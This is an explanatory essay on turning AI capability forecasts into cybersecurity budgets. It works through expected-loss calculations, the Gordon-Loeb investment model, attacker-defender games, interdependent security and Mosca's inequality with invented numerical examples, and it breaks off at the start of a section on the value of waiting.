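# How forecasts of AI capability shape spending on security

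## From a forecast to a security budget

Security spending pays for protection against attack or theft, such as staff who watch a network, software updates, guarded buildings, and backup systems that keep a hospital running when the main ones fail. The companies, AI developers and governments that buy this protection (defenders) have mostly done so in response to past attacks on themselves or others. AI makes this approach risky because AI systems are gaining skills that attackers can use, and some defenses take years to build. Part of the spending therefore has to rest on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when.

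Suppose the board of a British water company must set a three-year security budget in November 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the spy agency GCHQ that helps defend the country's computer networks, has just published its annual report. The report calls a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure "highly likely" by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. (Ransomware locks a victim's files or machines until the victim pays.) Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, wants organizations to invest more and warned those that have "got away with tech on the cheap", as quoted in AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). The board still has to decide how much more to spend. Banks received similar advice in May, when *The Bank, FCA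 and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* said their investment decisions "should reflect the emerging threat" but named no amount.

The NCSC's forecast could hardly have included a spending figure for the water company, because it concerns an attack somewhere on the nation's infrastructure and the company is one target among many. To turn the forecast into a budget, the board needs to know when the capability will exist, when attackers will get it, how likely they are to attack this company, how likely the attack is to succeed, how much it would cost, how much spending would reduce that cost, and how long the defense takes to build.

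### The links

AI forecasters usually predict when a capability will first exist, most likely inside the company that developed it. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that moment from when people use the capability widely and from when it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Security planners have less time to prepare than labor ministries, because a dangerous capability can do harm long before most people have it.

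An attacker still needs access to a capable model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for access with a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet through the developer's servers. It falls below 1 when the developer vets users, and it can rise above 1 when the developer publishes the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The paper's values are illustrative, but Russian hackers already adapt and retrain openly published models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

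Whether those attackers then target a particular defender depends on how many there are and how often each one tries. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two numbers separately because AI can increase both. Easier tools draw in less skilled people, and automation lets each attacker make more attempts. AsiaOne reported that the NCSC expects mainly this sort of change, with AI scaling up existing methods more than it uncovers new vulnerabilities.

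An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore multiplies the chances of the steps, each one conditional on success in the steps before it:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose an intruder gets into the water company's office network with probability 0.5, moves from there to the pump controls with probability 0.8, and disables them with probability 0.5. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Now suppose there are two ways into the office network, a fake email that works with probability 0.3 and an unpatched server that lets the intruder in with probability 0.4. If the two fail independently, the chance of entry is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. Perfect protection against fake emails would lower that only to 0.4, because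 the intruder could still use the server, so spending reduces risk most at a step the attacker cannot bypass.

Losses are hard to estimate even for attacks that have already happened. A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $260 million in direct losses and also hit its suppliers. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in damage from cybercrime worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes what defenders spend on protection. Victims who complained to the FBI in 2024 reported $16.6 billion in losses. The two totals measure different things, and a defender who uses one without checking what it includes can misjudge the loss by a factor of thirty.

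Economists describe what security spending achieves with a *breach probability function*, a formula that gives the chance of a successful attack at each level of spending. The best-known model that uses one is the Gordon-Loeb model. There is little real data for estimating such a function. The NCSC (2024) reported that firms that adopt Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic protections, are 92 percent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The scheme itself may not prevent that many claims, since firms that get certified probably take more care in other ways too. There is stronger evidence that ordinary measures matter. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, in the NCSC's latest figures, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of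 valid accounts.

The last factor is *lead time*, the time between deciding to build a defense and the day it works. A company can turn on software updates this week, but replacing pump controllers that weren't designed for the internet takes far longer.

### One multiplication

The *expected loss* from a harmful event is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. The table shows the expected loss for the water company and for a hospital group over the same three years. All the numbers are invented. Both boards accept the same forecast of an 80 percent chance that the capability will exist within that period, and each is considering a security program that would halve an attack's chance of success.

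| | Water company | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists within three years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Likely attackers get it, if it exists | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| They attack this defender, if they have it | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The attack succeeds, if they attack | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss from a successful attack | £50 million | £200 million |
| **Expected loss** | **£2 million** | **£43.2 million** |
| Saving if the program worked from the first day | £1 million | £21.6 million |
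| Lead time | 18 months | 6 months |
| **Saving after the lead time** | **£0.5 million** | **£18 million** |

The last row assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the three years, so the water company's program misses half of it and the hospital group's misses a sixth. It also excludes anything the programs save after the third year.

The same forecast has produced two spending ceilings, one 36 times the other. Certainty about the capability would not help much, since raising the forecast from 0.8 to 1.0 would only raise the water company's ceiling from £500,000 to £625,000. A forecast of 0.08 would cut both ceilings tenfold, so a change that large matters a good deal, but the forecast alone still does not determine a budget. Murray and colleagues make the same criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do. They point out that capability is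 only the source of the risk.

The multiplication has weaknesses of its own. It treats each attacker's campaign as a single event, whereas Anterola and colleagues count attempts per year, which suits frequent attacks better. They also subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. This is right for deciding whether to release a model, but probably wrong for a board buying backups, because backups also help against ransomware attacks that don't use AI, and the board should count both benefits.

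Splitting a risk into a chain of small steps makes each step easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues concede that the modeler must then write down particular paths and will inevitably miss some real ones. A missing path makes the total too low. Multiplying single best guesses also hides how uncertain each guess is, so the team asks experts for a range around every number. A computer then draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

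### Dates, hazard rates and lead times

The 80 percent in the table is one point on a *timeline forecast*, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. Suppose the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of arrival within one year, 50 percent within two and 80 percent within three, with the remaining 20 percent spread over later years and "never". The *median* is two years, because arrival by then is as likely as not. The *tails* are the unlikely ends of the distribution, here arrival within the first few months or only after decades.

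The median can be misleading when a project has a lead time. The water company's program takes 18 months, and the median forecast for the capability's arrival is two years. If arrival is equally likely at any moment within each year, there is a 35 percent chance that the capability arrives before the program is working. Another forecaster with the same median might give only a 5 percent chance of arrival in those 18 months, and a board that trusted this second forecaster could worry much less about its schedule.

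The *hazard rate* is the chance that the threat arrives in the next short period, given that it has not yet arrived. For yearly periods it is:

hazard in year *t* = P(arrival in year *t*) ÷ P(no arrival before year *t*)

In the forecast above, the hazard rate is 20 percent in the first year, 37.5 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.8) in the second, and 60 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.5) in the third. If the board waits a year and the capability doesn't arrive, the chance that it arrives within the next 18 months, before a program started that day could work, rises to 56 percent under the same forecast. The board may still find the quiet year reassuring. After the third year the hazard rate drops, because the remaining probability is spread over a long period.

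These dates are for the capability, and any attack would come later. More of the water company's risk therefore falls late in the three years than in the table, which makes a slow defense look somewhat better than the £500,000 figure suggests.

### What a defender would pay, and when the numbers run out

*Willingness to pay* is the most a defender would give up to remove or reduce a stated risk. For a company that cares only about average results, it equals the fall in expected loss, so the water company would pay up to £500,000 for its program. If a £50 million loss would bankrupt it, it might sensibly pay more. Willingness to pay is an upper limit, and the budget can be far lower when protection is cheap. For example, a small British business can get Cyber Essentials certification for £80 to £125 plus tax after a 75 percent government discount, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC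 Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

Two people who accept the same forecast can also want different things. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They add that knowing only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. A conditional forecast would be more useful, giving the chance of a successful attack with the new controllers and the chance without them.

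These calculations assume that the probabilities are reliable enough to multiply. Economists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known, or when good records allow people to agree on them, as with car theft. *Deep uncertainty* means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Much of the AI problem looks more like deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. A board can still put 0.25 in a table, but the result of the multiplication will look more reliable than it is. Some decision rules for such cases do not use probabilities.

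### Three kinds of defender

The water company and the hospital group are *ordinary organizations*, which protect their own services, data and money. In April 2026 British ministers warned that attackers would go after "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. Such a defender naturally counts its own losses. But the attack on Jaguar Land Rover's computers also hurt its suppliers. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a defender's choice that falls on others.

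For an AI developer the externality is larger. The developer protects model weights as well as the usual company secrets, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer loses a commercial lead, but the people the thief then attacks may lose much more, and the developer bears none of their losses unless a law or contract requires it to.

A *government* protects the public and shared systems, including against catastrophic misuse or failure of AI. It has reason to count the losses that companies leave out, including those that aren't financial. California's law on advanced AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Governments make rules for others and also spend directly. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Britain's recent commitments include £70 million for a center to find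 vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, £40 million for a unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, and a further £120 million for its AI Security Institute.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how such defenders use forecasts and how they should. Mathematical models can show what a defender should spend if the inputs are right, but they cannot supply the inputs. Records of past forecasts can help with those by giving some idea of how far to trust a predicted date. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a stated probability on people's choices, usually with small stakes. Budget data cover real spending, though they seldom show whether it changed because of a forecast or a recent break-in. Histories of long security programs show how much time a defense takes, but each history covers only one case.

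## How much to spend when the probability is known

£500,000 is the most the water company should pay for its program. A smaller program might give it most of the same protection, and adding a second program would probably prevent less than the first did. To choose an amount, the board has to know how quickly the benefit of an extra pound shrinks. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a simple model of this shrinking benefit, and much of the later work on the size of security budgets extends or disputes that model.

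### The Gordon-Loeb model

A company wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer database. Three numbers describe its position: the probability *p* that an attack comes, the probability *v* that the attack succeeds against the protection the company already has, and the loss *L* if it does. Gordon and Loeb call *v* the vulnerability. If the company spends nothing more, its expected loss is *v* × *p* × *L*. If it spends a further amount *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), where *S* is the breach probability function. The company should choose the *z* that gives the largest net benefit:

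net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × p × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the fall in expected loss minus the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the chance of a breach, but that each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. A company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar would reduce expected loss by less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

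The answer depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb worked with two shapes, which Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, write as:

dividing function: S = v ÷ (1 + az)^b

multiplying function: S = v^(az + 1)

Under the dividing function, the original vulnerability is divided by a number that grows with spending. Under the multiplying function, each additional dollar multiplies the remaining chance of a breach by the same fraction. In both, *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys.

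### A worked example

Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million and an attack is certain to come, so that *p* is 1 and the whole forecast sits in *v*. Let the dividing function apply, with *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 for each $1 million spent, so that S = v ÷ (1 + 0.5z). The first $2 million then halves the chance of a breach. Cutting it to a quarter takes $6 million, and cutting it to an eighth takes $14 million. The last dollar saves exactly a dollar when avL = (1 + az)², which makes the best amount to spend:

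z = (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a

| Chance of a breach before spending | Expected loss | Best spending | Chance of a breach after spending | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | nothing | 2% | 0% |
| 8% | $8 million | $2 million | 4% | 25% |
| 32% | $32 million | $6 million | 8% | 19% |

Security spending is worthwhile for the company only if the probability is above 2 percent. At 2 percent, the first dollar spent reduces expected losses by exactly one dollar, and below 2 percent it reduces them by less. If a forecaster raises the estimate from 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent, the estimated risk triples, but the company has no reason to change its budget because the estimate is still below 2 percent.

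Above the threshold, the best budget rises less than in proportion to the forecast chance of a breach. When that chance quadruples from 8 to 32 percent, the best budget only triples. If a breach were certain without new spending, the best budget would be only about $12 million, roughly twice the best budget at 32 percent.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of a bad forecast. Suppose the company believes the chance is 8 percent when it is really 32 percent. It spends $2 million, is left with a 16 percent chance of a breach, and pays an average of $18 million in spending and losses together, compared with $14 million under the right forecast. If it instead believes the chance is 32 percent when it is really 8 percent, it spends $6 million and pays an average of $8 million instead of $6 million, the same as if it had spent nothing. The underestimate costs twice as many extra dollars because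 more was at stake, but the extra cost as a proportion of the total under the right forecast is about the same for both errors.

### The 37 percent bound

In this example the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, whatever the forecast. That limit rises to about 30 percent when *b* is 2 and approaches 1/e (about 37 percent) as *b* grows further. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget stays below 1/e of the expected loss for both of their functions.

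*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the proof to all *log-convex* functions, in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. Lelarge gives a reason to expect this shape when a company can choose among many protections that work independently. Each protection multiplies the chance of a breach by some fraction, and a sensible company buys the best value first.

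To prove the bound, let *t* be the company's spending divided by the expected loss that remains afterwards. At the best budget, the last dollar spent removes one dollar of expected loss, and log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least as large a percentage of the loss remaining at that point. The original expected loss is therefore at least e^t times the remaining loss, so spending is at most t × e^(−t) of the original expected loss, which is never more than 1/e. This limit equals 1/e only when *t* is 1, so a company comes near the bound only if it spends about as much as it still expects to lose.

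Functions of other shapes can break the bound. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum. The best budget can then come close to 50 percent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and close to 100 percent without a technical condition on the function's smoothness. Willemson credits the economist Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which dropped the assumption that returns shrink steadily. In some of them, spending achieves little at first and more later. Some real defenses probably behave this way, such as a hospital's backup network that does little good until it is fully isolated.

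Even where the bound holds, it is a poor budget rule because it is an upper limit. If the company in the worked example always spent 37 percent of its expected loss, it would spend nearly twice the right amount at a probability of 32 percent. At a probability of 2 percent, it would spend about $740,000 when it should spend nothing.

### When a breach is nearly certain

The two functions lead to similar decisions about moderate risks but opposite decisions about extreme ones. The next table uses the same $100 million loss and value of *a*.

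| Chance of a breach before spending | Best spending, dividing function | Best spending, multiplying function |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing | $0.7 million |
| 8% | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 32% | $6.0 million | $5.1 million |
| 80% | $10.6 million | $19.6 million |
| 95% | $11.8 million | $34.7 million |
| 98% | $12.0 million | nothing |

Under the multiplying function, each $2 million multiplies the chance of a breach by *v*. If *v* is 8 percent, the first $2 million removes 92 percent of the risk. If *v* is 98 percent, the first $2 million lowers the chance of a breach only to 96 percent, which saves $1.96 million, less than it costs. Each further $2 million saves even less, so the company should spend nothing on protecting that information. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, and a summary by the Robert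 H. Smith School of Business (2007) at the University of Maryland adds that spending often brings a higher return on information of medium vulnerability.

Spending might also fall as vulnerability rises because the first improvements are so effective. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), in which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou restate the model for managers, describes an imaginary maker of household appliances that spends in steps of $1 million. They assume that spending reduces risk fastest where protection is worst, because the easy improvements haven't been made yet. For a database worth $100 million, the best budget is $4 million when the chance of a breach is 60 percent but only $3 million when it is 80 percent. The company stops sooner at 80 percent because the first $3 million removes nearly all the risk.

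The effect of a forecast on the best budget therefore depends on whether it concerns *p* or *v*. If AI lets attackers try more often, *p* goes up, and under either function a higher *p* never lowers the best budget. If AI lets attackers defeat defenses that used to hold, *v* goes up, and the best budget can rise or fall. The NCSC mainly expects more frequent attacks, which is the simpler case for a board. A forecast that AI will make every existing defense nearly useless would be a reason to look for a different kind of protection, or to stop keeping the data, before paying for more of the existing defenses.

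Nobody knows which function describes a given company. According to the Smith School's summary, tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model. But Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's functions matches any real case, and thinks researchers would have to find the right one separately for each area of application. The threshold and the less-than-proportional rise come from the dividing function. The multiplying function also has a threshold, but its best budget grows nearly sevenfold as the risk triples from 32 to 95 percent.

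### When the technology changes

The original model covers one period with one possible attack, so it can't be used to decide when to spend, and it ignores the way attacks cluster. In Callegaro and colleagues' model, each attack raises the chance of further attacks for a while, as happens after someone publishes a new vulnerability. In one of their simulations, the underlying rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, but each attack sets off 0.6 more on average, so the long-run rate is 67.5. A company that ignored these further attacks would estimate its expected loss at less than half the true value. Callegaro and colleagues also let protection wear out as technology ages, and they find that a company that adjusts its spending after each attack does significantly better than one with a fixed plan.

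*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) considers software that learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags departures from it, whereas older tools recognize only known threats. The paper argues that such software would lower the best level of spending because each dollar would buy more protection. The worked example only partly supports this. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 2, the best budget at a 32 percent risk falls from $6 million to $3.5 million, but at a 2 percent risk it rises from zero to $500,000, because protection is now worth its price. Better defensive tools would probably shrink some large budgets and create many small ones.

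AI can also add to the risk from inside the company. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy its own AI systems and how much to spend on securing them. More capable AI earns more for each unit deployed. Choi assumes that the firm also gives more capable systems wider access to its data and more authority to act, so that a break-in does damage in proportion to capability. The firm's profit is:

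profit = (capability + readiness) × deployment − deployment² ÷ 2 − expected security loss − security spending

Readiness stands for how well the firm has organized its work to make use of AI. The expected security loss is the chance of a break-in, deployment ÷ (deployment + security spending), multiplied by the damage, which is severity × deployment × capability. Severity measures how badly a break-in hurts this firm. When the firm chooses the most profitable combination, its security spending for each unit of AI deployed is:

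√(capability × severity) − 1

In Choi's model, the firm spends nothing on securing its AI if capability times severity is 1 or less. Above 1, spending per unit rises with the square root of that product. The model has a very different set-up from the worked example above, but it produces the same threshold and the same flattening curve.

The effect on deployment is more surprising. The table gives the best choices for a firm with severity 4 and readiness 4, in the model's abstract units.

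| AI capability | AI deployed | Security spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

As capability rises from 0.25 to 4, the firm deploys less AI, because the cost of securing each unit grows faster than the unit's earnings. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. A firm at capability 1 would turn down a free upgrade to capability 4. Above 4, earnings again grow faster than security costs, and deployment recovers. The paradox appears only when severity is above 1, and it goes away if the firm can use a more capable system without giving it more access.

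The assumption about access is therefore the weak point of the argument. Choi cites a survey in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but concedes that the survey does not show that access grows with capability. If access doesn't grow with capability, there is no paradox, and the firm has an ordinary problem with permissions. Either way, a forecast of better AI might lead such a firm to restrict what its systems can reach before it spends more on monitoring them.

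### Attackers who choose

So far *p* has been fixed, like the chance of a storm, but human attackers consider what a target is worth and how hard it is to break into. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) add an attacker who pays for each attempt and keeps trying while another attempt is worth the cost. If the chance of success per attempt is low enough, the attacker does not try at all. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that achieves this the *price of deterrence*.

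In one of their illustrations, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and each attempt succeeds 75 percent of the time if the defender spends nothing. The dividing function applies, with *a* and *b* both 1. A defender who expected a single attack would follow Gordon and Loeb and spend about 1.7. That budget makes little difference against an attacker who can keep trying, because the attacker responds to partial protection with more attempts. The attacker gives up once the defender spends about 6.9, which is also the defender's best choice. This is four times the Gordon-Loeb budget and more than 90 percent of the expected loss from a single attack.

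Ebel and Mitra show that the defender's best decision always takes one of three forms, which they call "all in" (spend enough to deter the attack), "some" and "none". A slight change in vulnerability can move the best budget from one form to another, so a small revision to a forecast could justify a very large change in spending. "All in" is the best choice when the defender's loss is large enough relative to the attacker's gain. In an extreme case of that imbalance, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 did more than $4 billion in economic damage and collected about $250,000 in ransom. But deterrence works only on attackers who care about the return, and investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea, whose motive remains unclear.

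Defenders can also make an attack less rewarding after it succeeds. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who protects an AI system and can pay for two things: finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, and repairing the system faster after a break-in. A *Stackelberg game* is one in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. Here the defender sets its rates of discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. The attacker stays away if:

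discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity) ÷ cost of search

Depending on prices, the defender's best plan is to add no spending, pay only for discovery, pay only for repair, pay for both while attacks continue, or pay enough to deter the attacker. In the main example, where both rates start at 1, the defender should add nothing if an extra unit of discovery costs at least 2 and an extra unit of repair costs at least 6. It should pay for deterrence if discovery costs 1 or less, or if repair costs 0.25 or less. At prices in between, it should pay for some protection but will still suffer break-ins. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, for example, it should pay for both, and the attacker still gets in a third of the time.

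Majumdar and Chavan then vary the attacker's cost of search, the parameter AI would most plausibly affect. The table uses their results for a discovery price of 0.6 and a repair price of 1.2. The spending column shows each increase in a rate multiplied by its price.

| Attacker's cost of search | Defender's best plan | Added spending | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | add nothing, since existing defenses already deter | 0 | 0% |
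| 0.6 | deter | 2.6 | 0% |
| 0.25 | fund both, attacks continue | 1.7 | 58% |
| 0.125 | fund repair only, attacks continue | 1.7 | 73% |

As attacks get cheaper, the best budget rises from zero to 2.6 and then falls by about a third. Once the attacker's costs are low enough, deterrence costs more than the break-ins it would prevent, so the defender should accept them and limit how long they last. Majumdar and Chavan say the numbers are illustrative, and real attackers may know much less about a defender's testing and repair than the attackers in their model do. But the table shows a second reason, besides the multiplying function, why a forecast of stronger attackers does not always justify a bigger budget.

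### Companies that were not worth attacking

Many ordinary companies have been in a position like the top row of that table. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", meaning companies with old software, few security staff and slow updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Most of these companies escaped serious attacks. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers, who had more vulnerable targets than they had time to attack and also risked arrest.

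Under the Gordon-Loeb threshold, neglecting security could have been rational. If the company with $100 million at stake faces a 5 percent chance of an attack, and an attack would succeed 32 percent of the time, its expected loss is $1.6 million. That is below the $2 million threshold, so the company should add nothing to its security spending. If the chance of an attack rises to 25 percent while the company's own systems stay the same, the expected loss is $8 million and the best budget jumps to $2 million.

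Murphy and Stone expect AI to cause this kind of change in three ways. AI agents can run attacks with little human supervision, people without training can launch them, and investigators will find it harder to trace the attackers. Attacks that used to cost more than they earned become profitable. One objection is that criminals have held back on purpose, for fear of provoking governments, and might continue to do so. Murphy and Stone answer that restraint is hard to coordinate when far more people can attack, and that attackers often misjudge how much damage they will do.

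Many of these companies may never have made such a calculation. Murphy and Stone suspect that many were wrong to feel safe even before AI, and their main example, the credit agency Equifax, looks more like inertia than calculation. In 2017, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how the company installed updates, but Equifax did not act on the audit's recommendations in time. A better forecast of attacks would have helped only if Equifax had also been able to act on it.

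### Losses and attacks that fall on others

Many of the people whose records Equifax lost had never chosen to deal with the company. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for all the harm a breach does to consumers, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little from society's point of view. *Investing in Cybersecurity* accounts for this by replacing the company's loss with the total loss to the company and everyone else. Suppose the breach in the worked example costs the company $100 million and other people $300 million. At an 8 percent risk, the company should spend $2 million if it counts only its own losses, but $6 million would be best for society. At a 2 percent risk, the company should spend nothing on its own account, but $2 million would be best for society. Companies are therefore most likely to ignore threats that forecasters call unlikely,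 even when some spending would benefit society. Losses on the scale of a whole society raise further problems that a larger value of *L* does not solve.

Even a company that bears all its own losses can spend the wrong amount, because its risk depends on what its neighbors do. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem in the early 2000s and called it *interdependent security*. Willemson summarizes their point as saying that players' decisions in a security game depend on one another.

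When two companies have linked networks, whether protection is worth buying can depend on whether the other company buys it. In a simple example, each company would lose £10 million in a breach. Without protection, each has a 40 percent chance of a direct break-in, and a break-in at one spreads to the other half the time. Protection costs £3.5 million and stops direct break-ins, but not intruders who arrive through the partner's network. If the partner has protection, buying it prevents £4 million in expected losses, which is more than it costs. If the partner has none, there is a 20 percent chance of infection through the partner that protection can't prevent, so buying it saves only £3.2 million. Each company therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. If neither buys protection, each expects to lose £5.2 million, whereas if both buy it, each pays only £3.5 million. But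 a company that buys protection alone faces an expected total cost of £5.5 million, including breach losses, so each may wait for the other to buy first.

Lelarge shows that in a large network, a company's incentive to buy protection depends on how well it stops infection from others. If it stops infection completely, each company that buys it makes the network safer and so reduces the next company's reason to buy, which leads companies to free-ride on one another. If it stops infection only partly, the incentive can grow as more companies buy, up to a point, and then shrink. Protection may then never become widespread unless enough companies adopt it at the same time. In Lelarge's model private spending is inefficient in both cases because no company counts the benefit it gives to the rest, but the remedies probably differ. A temporary subsidy or a common deadline might permanently raise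 adoption in the second case, while in the first, companies would go back to free-riding once the subsidy ended.

Private spending can also be too high. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected payoff. A company that strengthens its defenses may then only divert the attacker to someone else. For example, an attacker might be certain to cost one of two identical companies £10 million. Each is equally likely to be the victim, so each expects to lose £5 million. If one spends £1 million to become slightly harder to attack than the other, its expected loss falls by £5 million and the other's rises by the same amount. If the other company then matches that spending, each again expects to lose £5 million, and they have spent £2 million between them without reducing the risk to either.

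Bono concludes that companies spend too much on private defenses and too little on shared detection. An attack often leaves traces in several places, such as email, staff accounts and servers, and a defender who connects them can recognize the attack sooner. Bono models an organization with ten such places to watch and a fixed capacity for watching them. If what it learns in one place tells it nothing about the others, the attacker's advantage is ten times what it would be with a single place. If the information carries over halfway, the advantage is about 1.8 times, and if it carries over completely, the extra places give the attacker no advantage. Some campaigns are visible only to someone who can see traces from many organizations, but an organization that shares its own traces gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono bases the conclusion about spending on economic reasoning from this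 single-defender model and does not formally prove it for many defenders.

Whether society should want a company to spend more therefore depends on how the spending affects other people's risk. Installing updates on a server that could spread an infection also protects the neighbors, and companies will tend to do too little of it. A defense that mainly diverts attackers to another company is worth more to the buyer than to society. AI may make this diversion less important. Diversion matters most when attackers have time for only a few targets, which is how Murphy and Stone describe the past. If AI lets attackers go after every target worth attacking, one company's defenses no longer push an attack onto another, because the other company would have been attacked anyway. Bono's case that private defense is excessive would then be much weaker, but attacks would still harm customers, suppliers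 and linked networks.

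## When to start spending

A forecast of when a threat will arrive can change how much a company should spend this year, even if the chance that the threat ever arrives stays the same. Suppose a company is certain that a new kind of attack will one day cost it £50 million unless it builds a defense, which costs £10 million and takes a year. If the attack is fifteen years away, the company should wait, because £10 million invested at 4 percent grows to about £17 million in fourteen years and someone may invent a cheaper defense in the meantime. If the attack is six months away, the company can no longer finish the defense in time. As Callegaro and colleagues note, later researchers built dynamic versions of the Gordon-Loeb model to study this kind of timing question.

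### Mosca's inequality

The best-known rule about dates comes from cryptography. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can, could break much of the encryption now in use. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gave organizations a test for whether to worry already:

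act now if X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the information must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. X is added to Y because an attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it once the quantum computer exists. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs 8 years to switch, and expects the quantum computer in 15. X + Y is 33, which is more than 15, so the hospital should have started long ago. An attacker could read a record sent today for the last 10 of its 25 secret years, and a record sent just before the switch for the last 18.

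If the migration time (Y) alone is longer than the time until the old systems can be broken (Z), those systems will fail before the new ones are ready, and Mosca warns that there will be no quick fix. A defender who starts late can make up some time by rushing the migration, but this is expensive and disruptive, and it tends to leave new vulnerabilities.

For most attacks that use AI, X is zero. A gang that gets better ransomware in 2028, for example, cannot use it to lock computers in 2026. The test is then whether the defense takes longer to build than the threat takes to arrive. Exceptions include a thief who copies a million unsorted emails today and waits for a model good enough to find the secrets in them.

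The inequality needs a single date for Z, and the median is a poor choice. If the water company used the median, it would pass Mosca's test despite a 35 percent chance that the capability arrives before its program works. A careful board might instead use the date by which the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival, which for the water company is six months away. An earlier Z can also rule out a defense. When the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda began planning for a quantum deadline of 2029 instead of 2035, there was no longer time for the careful redesign he had meant to recommend.

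### The case for waiting

Mosca's inequality does not include costs, so it does not account for the benefit of waiting. In economics, a *real option* is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make, delay or drop an investment. The option to delay is worth most when a company cannot recover the money it spends and expects to learn something useful soon.

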